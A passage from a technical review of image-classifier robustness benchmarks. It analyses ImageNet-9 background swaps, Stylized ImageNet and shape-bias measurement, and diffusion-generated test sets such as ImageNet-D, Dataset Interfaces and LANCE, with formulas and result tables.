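Zhang and colleagues report that a ResNet-101 scored 81.85% on ImageNet-9 and 67.66% on ImageNet. ImageNet-9 was designed to be harder, but it gives the higher score because it has only nine possible labels. A classifier that mistakes a beagle for a basset is wrong on ImageNet but right on ImageNet-9, where both are dogs. Many of ImageNet's labelling errors don't matter on ImageNet-9 for the same reason. For example, a horned viper and a sidewinder are both reptiles.

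On unmodified photographs, ResNet-50 scored 77.6% with ImageNet's 1,000 classes and 96.2% with the nine broad ones, though the nine-class photographs are a selected set, which may account for part of the difference. Mismatched backgrounds lowered the nine-class score to 76.3%, close to the 1,000-class score. Subtracting a raw ImageNet-9 score from an ImageNet score therefore doesn't measure the effect of backgrounds.

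The ImageNet accuracy of 67.66% in Zhang and colleagues' paper is low for a ResNet-101, given that the smaller ResNet-50 reaches about 76%. They may have tested the model only on photographs from ImageNet-D's 113 classes, which ImageNet shares with ObjectNet. Those classes are household objects, while seven of ImageNet-9's nine are animals, so in that case the ImageNet and ImageNet-9 scores would also come from different kinds of objects.

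#### Which variant the ImageNet-D paper used

Zhang and colleagues give one ImageNet-9 score per model and do not name the variant. The best clue is a wide version of ResNet-50, the only ImageNet-trained network that Xiao and colleagues also tested. Its score of 81.41% in the ImageNet-D paper is closest to the 81.7% that Xiao and colleagues report on Mixed-Same, compared with 73.0% on Mixed-Rand and 95.8% on Original. The scores of all 20 ordinary classifiers and CLIP models in the ImageNet-D paper correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 4,050, the size of a single test variant, so they are probably not averages over several variants.

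That paper most likely used Mixed-Same, although a match for one network doesn't prove it, and the two groups may have used different trained versions of that network. If so, the paper's ImageNet-9 scores measure little about how models handle unusual backgrounds, because every object appears on a background from its own broad class. They mostly measure how well a model classifies cut-and-paste images.

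### Does the lack of realism matter?

Cutting and pasting leaves objects deformed and in the wrong place, as Zhang and colleagues complained. GrabCut can cut off a leg or leave a rim of the old background, and the manual check removed only the worst cases. The object also keeps its old position in the frame, so a dog may float in front of a cliff. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, a 2025 paper that tests on both benchmarks, also describes ImageNet-D's images as more realistic than cut-and-paste ones.

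These flaws affect raw accuracy far more than they affect the background gap. Mixed-Same images have the same rough edges, missing parts and repeated strips as Mixed-Rand images, so subtracting Mixed-Rand accuracy from Mixed-Same accuracy removes most of the flaws' effect. Xiao and colleagues included Mixed-Same for this reason. ResNet-50's accuracy fell by 13.9 points from Original to Mixed-Same, and by another 6.0 from Mixed-Same to Mixed-Rand. If we compared Original directly with Mixed-Rand, we would attribute all 19.9 points to the wrong background.

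The subtraction is not perfect. Some artefacts are worse in Mixed-Rand, since a rim of grass around a dog is hard to see on another lawn but obvious on water. Damage to the object may also make a classifier rely more on the background, which would widen the gap. The broad classes cause an error in the other direction. A background from the right class can still be wrong for the object, such as a duck pond behind an ostrich, which lowers accuracy on Mixed-Same and narrows the gap.

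Later experiments suggest that visible edges explain little of the effect. In *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, Li (2026) pasted eight kinds of object onto eight kinds of background, using outlines from COCO, another photograph collection. Li used one group of classifiers to find the hardest pairing of objects with backgrounds, then tested it on other classifiers and new photographs. Those classifiers averaged 43.7% accuracy with the hardest pairing and 50.3% with random pairings. The drop stayed between 6 and 7 points when Li blurred the objects' edges or trimmed them by a pixel.

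Li also pasted each object back onto its own photograph. On the new photographs, 14 of the 20 classifiers gained or lost at most 8 correct answers out of 800. This is weaker evidence that pasting is harmless, because an object pasted over itself leaves hardly any visible edge.

Bersch and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by a different method. They measured how abruptly the image changes at the object's boundary in 30,000 composites, then adjusted statistically for this abruptness and for the object's size and placement. Accuracy still fell with distance for all 35 models. Both studies used better outlines than GrabCut produces, so edges could matter somewhat more in ImageNet-9. Even so, the complaint about realism is a good reason to distrust raw ImageNet-9 accuracy but a much weaker reason to distrust the gap.

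### Large objects in the middle of the frame

ImageNet-9 keeps each object at its original size and position, and photographers usually put their subject in the centre. *Corner Cases* (Fatima, Jung and Keuper, 2025) found that most objects in ImageNet's validation photographs are near the centre, and that their bounding boxes fill about half the image on average.

To see whether this matters, they cut out each object's box, filled the hole using a neural network, then shrank the box and pasted it onto either its own background or a random one. The table shows the accuracy of a standard ResNet-50 on objects in the centre, with ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

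| Share of the image that the box fills | Own background | Random background | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1/4 | 65.9% | 46.6% | 19.3 |
| 9/64 | 56.5% | 28.4% | 28.0 |
| 1/16 | 38.6% | 8.7% | 29.9 |

The background matters more when the object is small. For the smallest objects, the ResNet-50 lost more than three quarters of its correct answers when the background changed. Moving the object to a corner affected this network much less, but it lowered the accuracy of a version trained with heavier data augmentation from 45.1% to 36.4% on the largest objects with random backgrounds.

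These differences can't be compared directly with ImageNet-9's gap, because Fatima and colleagues used finer classes and pasted whole rectangles, which include some of the old background. The pattern still suggests that ImageNet-9 underestimates the problem for uses where objects are small, such as wildlife cameras.

### Few classes and familiar backgrounds

Nine classes are too few to represent the effect of backgrounds in general, because the effect varies so much between combinations of object and background. In Li's experiment, putting airplanes in front of buildings lowered accuracy on airplanes by about 23 points compared with random backgrounds, while putting cars in front of clouds slightly raised accuracy on cars. An average over so few classes depends heavily on which ones are included. ImageNet-9 has no furniture, clothing or kitchen equipment, so its gap may not apply to a backpack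 in a wheat field.

Broad classes also hide errors. If a strange background makes a classifier mistake one breed of dog for another, ImageNet-9 counts the answer as correct.

The backgrounds are also limited to those from photographs of the same nine classes, so ImageNet-9 can't test an object in a setting where none of those classes appears. Because the backgrounds have no descriptions, a researcher can find out that a failure involved a background from a bird photograph, but not whether classifiers in general have trouble with snow or sand.

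Cut-and-paste benchmarks can avoid both limits. *ImageNet-BG* (Piekarek and Szyc, 2025) places ImageNet objects on scenes from SUN397, a separate collection of photographs, and on textures and plain colours. People rated the quality of the images, so testers can leave out the least convincing ones.

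## Stylized ImageNet and the texture-shape conflict images

An ordinary photograph of a cat shows both its outline and its fur, so you can't tell from it which of the two a classifier uses. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) separated shape from texture by replacing objects' textures with unrelated ones.

Later papers sometimes use the name "Stylized ImageNet" for two sets of images made by the same researchers. Stylized ImageNet proper is a copy of ImageNet repainted in the styles of paintings, and is meant mainly for training. The other set is 1,280 cue-conflict images meant for testing, each combining the shape of one class with the texture of another.

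### How AdaIN repaints a photograph

Geirhos and colleagues made Stylized ImageNet by rendering each ImageNet training and validation photograph in the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434. A lemur keeps its outline, but brushstrokes replace its fur. Because the style is random, an image's texture no longer indicates its class.

They used adaptive instance normalization (AdaIN), a method that Huang and Belongie published in 2017. A trained network first turns the photograph and the painting into feature maps, grids of numbers that each record how strongly one visual pattern appears at each place. AdaIN then rescales each of the photograph's maps:

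AdaIN(x, y) = σ(y) · (x − μ(x)) / σ(x) + μ(y)

Here x is a feature map of the photograph, y is the same map for the painting, and μ and σ are a map's mean and standard deviation over all positions. Suppose a map has mean 2 and standard deviation 1 in the photograph, and mean 5 and standard deviation 3 in the painting. A position with value 4 in the photograph is two standard deviations above the photograph's mean, so its new value is 5 + 3 × 2 = 11. Positions that stood out in the photograph still stand out, which preserves the layout, but the overall strength and contrast of each pattern come from the painting. A second network turns the rescaled maps back into a picture.

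The setting α, between 0 and 1, controls how far the result moves from the original maps to the rescaled ones. Geirhos and colleagues set it to 1, the full effect.

To check that stylization removes texture as a cue, they tested BagNets, networks that process only small patches and cannot relate distant parts of an image. A BagNet limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels reached 70.0% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, but only 10.0% when they trained and tested it on Stylized ImageNet. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on the stylized images reached 79.0% on them.

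The same ResNet-50 also reached 82.6% top-5 accuracy on ordinary photographs, while one trained only on ordinary photographs reached 16.4% on stylized ones. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that what a network learns from stylized images carries over well to photographs. But the comparison is not quite even, because the stylized training started from a network already trained on ordinary ImageNet.

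Geirhos's code repository, *Stylized ImageNet*, offers the set as a drop-in replacement for ImageNet during training, but it works better as an addition. Training on stylized images alone lowered ResNet-50's top-1 accuracy on photographs from 76.1% to 60.2%. Training on both sets and then fine-tuning on photographs alone raised accuracy from 76.1% to 76.7% and a standard object-detection score from 70.7 to 75.1. Joint training without fine-tuning also lowered mCE on ImageNet-C from 76.7% to 69.3%.

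### The cue-conflict images and shape bias

The cue-conflict images cover 16 broad categories, such as cat, car, clock and elephant. Geirhos and colleagues collected 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 photographs of textures. For an animal, the texture was a close-up of its skin or fur. For bottles and other manufactured objects, which have no distinctive surface, it was a picture crowded with copies of the object. They kept only photographs that all four of their test networks classified correctly.

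They merged the photographs with a method older than AdaIN. The older method repeatedly adjusts an image's pixels until the image's features in a neural network resemble those of the object photograph and the correlations between features resemble those of the texture photograph. This would have been far too slow for all of ImageNet, but using a different method for the test meant that a network trained on Stylized ImageNet could not do well just by learning patterns specific to AdaIN.

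There are five images for each of the 16 × 16 pairs of shape and texture, which makes 1,280. In 80 of them, the shape and the texture come from the same category, so Geirhos and colleagues left those out when they calculated shape bias:

shape bias = n_shape / (n_shape + n_texture)

For an image of a cat with elephant skin, the label "cat" adds one to n_shape, "elephant" adds one to n_texture, and an unrelated label such as "clock" adds to neither.

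Ten people were told that there was no right or wrong answer, then saw each image for a fifth of a second and clicked on one of 16 icons. The table compares their answers with those of networks from 2012 to 2015.

| Observer | Shape bias |
|---|---:|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |
| ResNet-50 trained on Stylized ImageNet | 81% |

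People still showed a substantial shape bias when told to ignore shape and click on the texture. The last row shows that the networks' low shape bias does not come from the architecture alone. Geirhos and colleagues suggested that networks classify by texture because texture is enough to solve ImageNet, so training does little to make them learn other features.

Geirhos and colleagues first tried simpler images, including black silhouettes and line drawings, on which the networks did much worse than people. But those images look so unlike photographs that the networks might have failed for that reason alone. Cue-conflict images look more like photographs, so they reduce this problem but don't remove it. Geirhos and colleagues noted that many of the cue-conflict images seemed hard for both people and networks to recognize.

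Shape bias excludes every image for which a classifier's answer matches neither the shape nor the texture. In *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, Wolff and Wolff (2022) repeated the test with a ResNet-50 and found a shape bias of 21.4%, but only 65.8% of its answers matched either the shape or the texture. It therefore classified about 14% of the images by shape and 52% by texture, and the remaining 34% did not affect its shape bias.

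### Which set the ImageNet-D paper tested

Zhang and colleagues report each model's accuracy on both ImageNet-D and "Stylized-ImageNet". The "Stylized-ImageNet" scores probably come from the 1,280 cue-conflict images. For all 20 ordinary classifiers and CLIP models, the score matches a whole number of correct answers out of 1,280. ResNet-101's 22.66%, for example, is 290 correct answers. Only about one in eight percentages with two decimals matches a whole number in this way, so 20 matches are very unlikely to be a coincidence.

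The scores also look too high for Stylized ImageNet proper. Zhang and colleagues report a top-1 accuracy of 21.2% for ResNet-18. In the original study, the larger ResNet-50 had the right class among its top five predictions for only 16.4% of the stylized photographs.

This remains an inference. Only one of the five scores for vision-language models corresponds to a whole number out of 1,280, perhaps because the testers left out some replies or scored them differently. Zhang and colleagues' description of the benchmark mentions both AdaIN and cue conflict, so it doesn't settle the question.

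If the inference is right, "accuracy" probably means the share of images that a model labels with the shape's category. Wolff and Wolff's results fit this reading. If their ResNet-50 also correctly classified the 80 images without a conflict, it would score about 19%, close to the 21% to 23% that Zhang and colleagues report for four other ResNets.

Many of the "errors" would then name the texture. A classifier that answers "elephant" for a cat covered in elephant skin has detected something that is in the picture. As with ImageNet-9, the score also covers only a few broad categories (16 here), so it can't be compared directly with ImageNet accuracy.

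### The texture covers the whole picture

Stylized ImageNet tests robustness to little besides changes in surface appearance, because the object keeps its pose, position and surroundings. Colours change along with the texture, so the dataset can't separate their effects.

The painting's style also covers the background, so a tester can't change the textures of a backpack and the classroom behind it separately. Because the styles come from random paintings, a tester also can't trace a failure to a particular kind of surface, such as a knitted one. ImageNet-D's prompts, by contrast, include the texture or material.

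The cue-conflict images have a related problem. Their objects originally stood on a plain white background, but style transfer spreads the texture over the background too. The texture may therefore fill the whole picture while the shape takes up only part of it. To test whether this affects the result, Wolff and Wolff edited the images and gave them to the same ResNet-50.

| Change to the cue-conflict images | Shape bias | Images classified by shape or texture |
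|---|---:|---:|
| None | 21.4% | 65.8% |
| Landscape as the background | 55.2% | 58.8% |
| White background | 66.3% | 66.3% |
| White background, object at 50% size | 87.7% | 57.1% |
| White background, object at 25% size | 89.1% | 42.7% |

Removing the texture around the object turned a strong texture bias into a shape bias. Some of the change could be due to the white background making the outline clearer, but shape bias also more than doubled with a landscape background, where the outline has less contrast. Shrinking the object raised shape bias further, probably because the textured area shrinks with the square of the object's size, while the length of the outline shrinks only in proportion. The result at the smallest size is less informative because the network identified neither the shape nor the texture correctly in most images.

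Geirhos and colleagues had tried something similar by filling silhouettes with texture and leaving the background white. The networks' texture bias became weaker but did not disappear. Wolff and Wolff attribute the difference to the lines inside an object, which are also part of its shape. Style transfer preserves many of these lines, whereas a silhouette has none.

### Shape and texture are hard to separate and unequally clear

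Some textures contain shapes. A picture crowded with bottles has bottle outlines all over it, so a classifier that outputs "bottle" may have detected a small shape instead of a surface pattern.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, tested statistically for such leakage. They compared how well networks recognized each category in cue-conflict images with how well they recognized it in silhouettes and line drawings. If the two cues were cleanly separated, shape accuracy should follow accuracy on both kinds of drawing, and texture accuracy should follow neither. Shape accuracy mainly followed accuracy on the line drawings and was hardly related to accuracy on the silhouettes, which suggests that the images convey local contours better than overall form. Texture accuracy was also related to accuracy on the drawings.

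The two cues also differ in how easy they are to recognize. Style transfer offers no control over their relative strength, and a keyboard rendered in elephant skin may no longer look like a keyboard. Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in cue-conflict images. The participants named the shape correctly 78% of the time and the texture only 42%. Agreement between participants, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.73 for shapes but 0.29 for textures.

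This complicates the comparison between people and networks. Some of people's 95.9% shape bias may come from textures they could not identify, rather than from a tendency to ignore texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) pointed out that the icons on the response screen showed the outlines of objects, which could also have steered unsure participants towards the shape.

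### A ratio hides how well a model recognizes either cue

A model that classifies 8% of the images by shape and 2% by texture has the same shape bias, 80%, as a model that classifies 80% by shape and 20% by texture. Yet the first model chooses neither the shape nor the texture label for 90% of the images. Shape bias can also rise when a model gets worse at recognizing textures without getting better at recognizing shapes.

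Adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist small image changes designed to cause errors, has a similar effect. Kim and colleagues found a shape bias of 74% for one strongly adversarially trained ResNet-50, compared with 22% for the ordinary version. But the adversarially trained network was worse than the ordinary one at recognizing shapes shown without competing texture.

The scoring also limits the possible answers to the 16 categories. If a network's best guess is "rabbit" and its second is "cat", the benchmark ignores "rabbit" and counts "cat" as the network's answer. Kim and colleagues scored ImageNet-trained convolutional networks with and without this limit. With the limit, the networks averaged 20% accuracy on the shape cue and 30% on the texture cue. With every ImageNet label allowed, they averaged 4% and 21%.

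For ResNet-50, this choice lowers the ratio only slightly, from 22% to below 20%, but it has more effect on the absolute scores. The networks rarely ranked the shape's category first among all labels, so much of their apparent recognition of shape depends on excluding other labels.

### REFINED-BIAS

Kim and colleagues built a replacement, REFINED-BIAS, that shows each cue by itself. Its 6,000 images cover 20 classes, ten with a distinctive shape, such as hourglass, and ten with a distinctive texture, such as strawberry or brain coral. To make a shape image, the researchers cut the object out of its photograph, blurred its surface and drew its contours in white on black. To make a texture image, they cut patches from inside the object and rearranged them so that no outline remained.

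They replaced the ratio of correct answers with a score based on the rank of the correct class among all possible answers:

sensitivity = (1/N) Σᵢ 1/rᵢ

N is the number of images and rᵢ is the rank of the correct class for image i. A correct first guess adds 1 to the sum, a correct second guess 1/2, and a correct hundredth guess 1/100. Each model gets one score for shape and one for texture, so a model that is good at both no longer looks the same as a model that is bad at both. Dividing shape sensitivity by the sum of shape and texture sensitivity gives the model's relative preference for shape.

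| ResNet-50 version | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity | Shape bias on cue-conflict images |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary training | 0.56 | 0.57 | 22% |
| ImageNet and Stylized ImageNet together | 0.73 | 0.51 | 37% |
| Strong adversarial training | 0.43 | 0.50 | 74% |

On these images, an ordinary ResNet-50 recognizes shapes and textures about equally well. Adding Stylized ImageNet to its training improves its recognition of shapes, as Geirhos and colleagues intended.

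People find the cues in REFINED-BIAS much clearer. Among 66 participants, agreement was 0.98 for shapes and 0.80 for textures, compared with 0.73 and 0.29 on the cue-conflict images. Convolutional networks averaged 46% accuracy on shapes and 63% on textures over the full label set, compared with 4% and 21%. Part of the networks' improvement follows from the design, because REFINED-BIAS tests shape and texture separately. On a cue-conflict image, a network can give only one first answer, so a texture answer rules out a shape answer.

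To validate the benchmark, Kim and colleagues predicted how five kinds of training should affect ResNet-50's preference for shape or texture. They expected four to shift it towards shape and adversarial training to have no effect. Results on REFINED-BIAS matched all five predictions, while results on the cue-conflict images matched only the predicted shift towards shape in networks trained on images with distorted textures.

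This evidence depends on the predictions being right and on the choice of classes. When Kim and colleagues used classes without a clearly distinctive shape or texture, none of the four expected shifts was statistically significant. The shape classes also differ from the texture classes, so equal scores on the two may not mean that a model uses both cues equally for the same object. White contours on black look very different from photographs, which is why Geirhos and colleagues had moved away from line drawings.

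The new scores help explain a disagreement about whether shape bias makes a model more accurate. Among ResNet-50s trained in different ways, those with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to have a lower shape bias on the cue-conflict images, but the relationship was reversed among different architectures. A single ratio can't show an improvement in recognizing both shapes and textures. Using separate scores, Kim and colleagues found that the more accurate ResNet-50s were generally better at both, as were larger models in the OpenCLIP and DINOv2 families.

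### Removing one feature at a time

A classifier's answer when two cues conflict does not necessarily show which cue it needs in an ordinary photograph. Burgert and colleagues therefore removed features instead of setting them against each other. They took 800 ImageNet photographs from the same 16 categories and made four altered versions of each:

- **Global shape:** they cut the image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces.
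- **Local shape:** they did the same with a 6 × 6 grid, which also breaks up the parts of the object.
- **Texture:** they applied a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but largely preserves edges.
- **Colour:** they converted the image to greyscale.

Twenty people classified the images by clicking on category names instead of icons. The table shows accuracy on the altered images divided by accuracy on the originals.

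| Observer | Global shape removed | Local shape removed | Texture removed | Colour removed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its accuracy without texture but only 28% without local shape. Burgert and colleagues concluded that such networks depend mainly on local shape and have no built-in texture bias. Better training greatly reduced this dependence in the same architecture, and CLIP's results were close to people's on every test.

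The features that ResNet-50s rely on depend on the kind of image. They relied more on texture in satellite and aerial photographs, and heavily on colour in several sets of medical images.

#### Unequal damage

This argument assumes that the alterations are equally severe, and they may not be. Burgert and colleagues found that a bilateral filter of about the strength they used left roughly half of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the original edge structure. Shuffling also creates false edges where the pieces meet, which may confuse a network in ways unrelated to shape. A larger loss of accuracy after shuffling could therefore mean only that the shuffle damaged the images more.

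Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, published in July. They measured how much each alteration blurs the differences between categories, using hand-designed measurements of colour and pattern instead of a neural network:

J = scatter between categories / scatter within categories

SDI = 1 − J(altered images) / J(original images)

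SDI stands for Semantic Degradation Index. If J falls from 2.0 for the original photographs to 1.5 after blurring, the categories have become harder to tell apart and the SDI is 0.25. An SDI of zero means the alteration left the categories as separable as before.

Jiang and colleagues removed texture with Gaussian blur and disrupted shape by smoothly warping the image, which avoids the false edges that shuffling creates. They varied the strength of both and compared their effects at similar SDI values. All five convolutional networks, including ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt, lost more accuracy from the blur than from the warping. This suggests that the networks depend more on texture than on shape, the opposite of Burgert and colleagues' conclusion.

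The reversal that Jiang and colleagues found may come partly from the alterations themselves, because they changed both of them as well as matching their severity. Blur also damages shape. At a typical setting, it reduced one of their two measures of edge structure to 57% of its original value, so weaker outlines may explain some of the accuracy lost to blur. The matching also depends on which measurements go into J, though three other ways of measuring the separation between categories gave broadly similar trends.

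### What survives of the texture-bias claim

When a texture from another category fills the picture, an ordinary ResNet-50 usually classifies by the texture, while people usually classify by the shape. This original observation holds up, since three groups have tested the network on the unedited cue-conflict images and all found a shape bias of 21% to 22%.

The finding does not extend to every convolutional network trained on ImageNet, so a single shape-bias figure for these networks is a poor guide to any particular one. In Kim and colleagues' tests, InceptionV3 had a shape bias of 50%. AlexNet had 26%, compared with 43% in the original study, probably because the two groups used separately trained versions.

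It is also unclear whether such networks depend more on texture than on shape in ordinary photographs. Burgert et al. and Jiang et al. reached opposite answers using different pairs of alterations, neither of which removes one feature cleanly. Applying both pairs to the same networks at matched severity would show how much of the disagreement comes from the choice of alterations.

The difference between people and older networks is better supported. The ResNet-50 with basic training lost more accuracy than people did whichever feature Burgert and colleagues removed, and their test did not depend on conflicting cues or outline icons. CLIP and the better-trained ResNet-50 lost much less accuracy, which suggests that the difference came largely from the training methods of the time.

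Shape bias is still not a good measure of robustness to unusual surfaces. In a cue-conflict image, the texture belongs to a competing class, so the classifier has to choose between two labels that both have some support. A knitted backpack also has an unusual surface, but knitting doesn't suggest another of the 16 categories, so a model could label every elephant-skinned cat "elephant" and still recognize the backpack.

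## How text-to-image models are used to produce test images

The three older benchmarks contain only altered versions of existing photographs, so none of them can show a knitted backpack. Zhang and colleagues gave the prompt "A knitted backpack" to Stable Diffusion, a publicly available text-to-image diffusion model, and used the result as a candidate test image.

### The case for generated images

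Zhang and colleagues say that this approach offers more varied combinations, gives control over the whole scene, produces images that look more realistic, costs less than using photographs, and will improve as generators improve.

The claim about variety has the best support. Zhang and colleagues paired 113 object classes with 547 backgrounds, textures and materials, which makes 61,811 combinations. ImageNet-9 has only nine classes. But after selection for difficulty, the finished ImageNet-D has only 4,835 images, so at least 92% of the possible pairs are missing. It also has no blur or noise, so it can supplement ImageNet-C but not replace it.

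A prompt can name a background, a texture or a material, but the generator may not produce it. The crowd workers who checked ImageNet-D's images answered two questions about the object but were not asked whether the background, texture or material matched the prompt.

Zhang and colleagues' only evidence of realism is a set of example images shown beside examples from the older benchmarks. A common measure of realism is the Fréchet inception distance (FID). A trained network turns every image in two collections into a vector, and the FID compares the mean and spread of the two sets of vectors, so a lower value means that the collections are more alike. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *ImageNet-E*, found an FID to ImageNet of 15.57 for their own images with random backgrounds, against 34.99 for ImageNet-9. But the two sets cover different classes, and the ImageNet-E images are real photographs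 in which a diffusion model replaced the background, so the result is weak evidence about the realism of images made from a prompt alone.

Zhang and colleagues support their claim about cost by noting that ObjectNet needed thousands of workers. ImageNet-D still needed graduate students and 679 crowd workers to check its images, and the paper gives no figures for money or computing time. The claim about future improvement is a prediction, since they used only one generator, Stable Diffusion 2.1.

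### How a diffusion model makes a picture

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, a program mixes a real image x₀ with random noise ε in varying proportions:

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

The step number t starts at 0, where ᾱ_t is 1 and the image is clean. As t grows, ᾱ_t shrinks almost to 0 and the image becomes nearly pure noise. A neural network receives x_t and t and learns to predict ε. Its prediction ε̂ also gives an estimate of the clean image, because one can rearrange the formula:

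x̂₀ = (x_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε̂) / √ᾱ_t

Suppose a pixel has the value 0.5, its noise is −1 and ᾱ_t is 0.64. The noisy value is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.6 × 1 = −0.2. If the network correctly predicts −1, the second formula gives (−0.2 + 0.6) / 0.8 = 0.5.

To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise. The network's first estimate of the clean image is vague, so the program removes only a little of the noise, runs the network again and repeats this, often 50 or 100 times.

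The prompt influences every step. A text encoder turns it into vectors, which the network receives along with the noisy image. Most programs strengthen the prompt's effect by running the network twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt, and exaggerating the difference:

ε̂ = ε_empty + w · (ε_prompt − ε_empty)

With w = 1, the program uses the unmodified prediction for the prompt. A larger w makes images follow the prompt more closely but also more alike. Stable Diffusion performs all these steps on a compressed version of the image, and a decoder turns the final result into pixels.

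A number called the seed determines the starting noise, so an experimenter can reproduce a picture by reusing its seed and prompt. The early steps largely settle the layout, and the later ones add surfaces and detail. A new prompt changes the predictions from the first step, so "a backpack" and "a backpack in the snow" can have different layouts even with the same seed.

### Plain prompting: ImageNet-D

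Zhang and colleagues filled in three templates with every combination of class and nuisance. The nuisance names come from Broden, a dataset of images labelled with visual concepts.

| Prompt template | Nuisances tried | Resulting prompt |
|---|---|---|
| A [category] in the [background] | 468 backgrounds | A plunger in the badminton court |
| A [texture] [category] | 47 textures | A freckled spatula |
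| A [category] made of [material] | 32 materials | A backpack made of leather |

Each image takes its label from the category in its prompt. Each prompt names only one nuisance, such as a texture or a background, so the set has a knitted backpack in a wheat field only if the generator happened to produce one.

When prompts describe the same object against different backgrounds, the generator draws a new object each time. A classifier that fails on a backpack in a wheat field may have failed because of the field or because this particular backpack looks like a sleeping bag.

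A comparison with plain generated backpacks would at least show how much the wheat field lowers accuracy on average. Zhang and colleagues instead compare accuracy on ImageNet-D with accuracy on ImageNet's photographs. The difference combines the effects of the nuisance, the change from photographs to generated images, and the selection of difficult images.

Zhang and colleagues kept only generated images that several models had misclassified, and this had a large effect on accuracy. Before the selection, a CLIP model classified 94% to 96% of the generated images correctly, compared with 74.6% of ImageNet's photographs. An unusual background, texture or material rarely caused an error by itself.

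### Learned class words: Dataset Interfaces

Vendrow, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Dataset Interfaces*, show that a plain prompt can produce badly misleading test images. They asked Stable Diffusion for "a photo of a plate in the grass", and an ImageNet-trained classifier recognized the plate in only 2% of the pictures. The main reason was the lack of food on the plates, rather than the grass. Plates in ImageNet's photographs usually have food on them, while Stable Diffusion's were almost always empty, even when the prompt did not mention grass.

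Vendrow and colleagues generated images of plates that looked like ImageNet's. The classifier recognized 90% of the plates when no setting was specified, 75% when they were in the grass, and only 6% when they were empty. The researchers also photographed real plates with and without food, on a table and in the grass, and the results again suggested that the missing food caused the classifier's errors.

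#### Textual inversion

To get plates like ImageNet's, Vendrow and colleagues used a method called textual inversion, which adds a new word to the generator's vocabulary. A text encoder represents each word by a vector. Textual inversion leaves the generator unchanged and searches for the vector v that best describes a set of example photographs:

v* = argmin over v of the average of ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t, "a photo of a [v]")‖²

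Here x_t is one of the example photographs mixed with noise ε, and ε_θ is the generator's prediction of that noise. The generator predicts the noise more accurately when v describes the photographs well. Vendrow and colleagues ran 3,000 optimization steps on the training photographs for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They could then use the learned word in ordinary prompts, such as "a photo of a [plate word] in the grass". They call the result ImageNet*.

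The learned words bring the pictures closer to ImageNet, though a considerable distance remains. In *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) generated 200 pictures for each of 100 classes. Replacing the ordinary class names with learned words lowered the FID to ImageNet from 33.8 to 27.1 and raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on the pictures from 68% to 74%.

#### What a learned word holds fixed

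A learned word keeps the typical appearance of a class roughly constant, but the individual object changes, so the plate in the grass is a different plate from the one on the table. An experimenter can therefore attribute a difference in average accuracy to the grass with some confidence, but can't say why the classifier failed on a particular picture.

The word comes from whole photographs, so it may also pick up whatever usually appears with the object. This helps with the plates, because a plain prompt leaves out the food. It could be a problem for a fish that people usually photograph in an angler's hands, since the hands might then appear in every setting.

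Vendrow and colleagues used the method to build a benchmark with 23 shifts, including backgrounds, weather, lighting, colours and art styles. They used CLIP to discard pictures that seemed to lack the object or the shift. They kept 80.3% of the pictures "in the grass", 48.3% of those "in the rain", and only 29.9% of those with a person beside the object. To keep the comparison fair, they measured each drop in accuracy against ordinary generated pictures of the same classes, and left out classes with fewer than five remaining pictures.

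They then compared many classifiers on each shift. "In the water" and "studio lighting" lowered accuracy by similar amounts on average. But classifiers that did better on ordinary generated pictures also did much better on objects in the water, and gained less under studio lighting. Progress on ordinary pictures generally carried over better to new backgrounds than to new lighting, a difference that a benchmark with only one kind of shift would not show.

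### Editing real photographs: LANCE and ImageNet-E

An experimenter can get closer control by starting from a photograph and changing one part of it. The original then serves as the comparison, as it does in ImageNet-C.

#### Changing one phrase in a caption

Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues (2023), in *LANCE*, automated this for photographs from 15 ImageNet classes that models often recognize by their surroundings. Their program works as follows:

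1. A captioning model describes the photograph, for example as a dog sled pulled by huskies.
2. A language model changes one aspect of the caption: the subject, another object, an adjective, the background or the type of image (such as photo or sculpture). It might replace the huskies with schnauzers.
3. The program discards the new caption if the edit is too close in meaning to the class name, since the label might then be wrong.
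4. It runs the diffusion process in reverse to find the noise from which the generator would produce the original photograph.
5. It generates a new picture from that noise with the edited caption.

In step 4, reversing the process usually gives noise from which the generator reproduces the photograph only roughly. Null-text inversion corrects this by adjusting the vector for the empty prompt at each denoising step until the output closely matches the photograph. In step 5, prompt-to-prompt reuses the original's attention maps, which record which parts of the image relate to each other and to each word. This keeps most of the layout in place while the edited phrase takes effect.

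Prabhu and colleagues also reconstructed the photographs without changing the captions, to check whether the generator itself causes errors. The table gives top-1 accuracy for models available in 2023.

| Model | Original photographs | Reconstructed | Edited |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ResNet-50 | 79.9% | 79.9% | 74.0% |
| ViT-B | 85.4% | 85.4% | 79.0% |
| ConvNeXt | 85.4% | 85.2% | 81.2% |
| CLIP | 56.3% | 55.9% | 48.3% |

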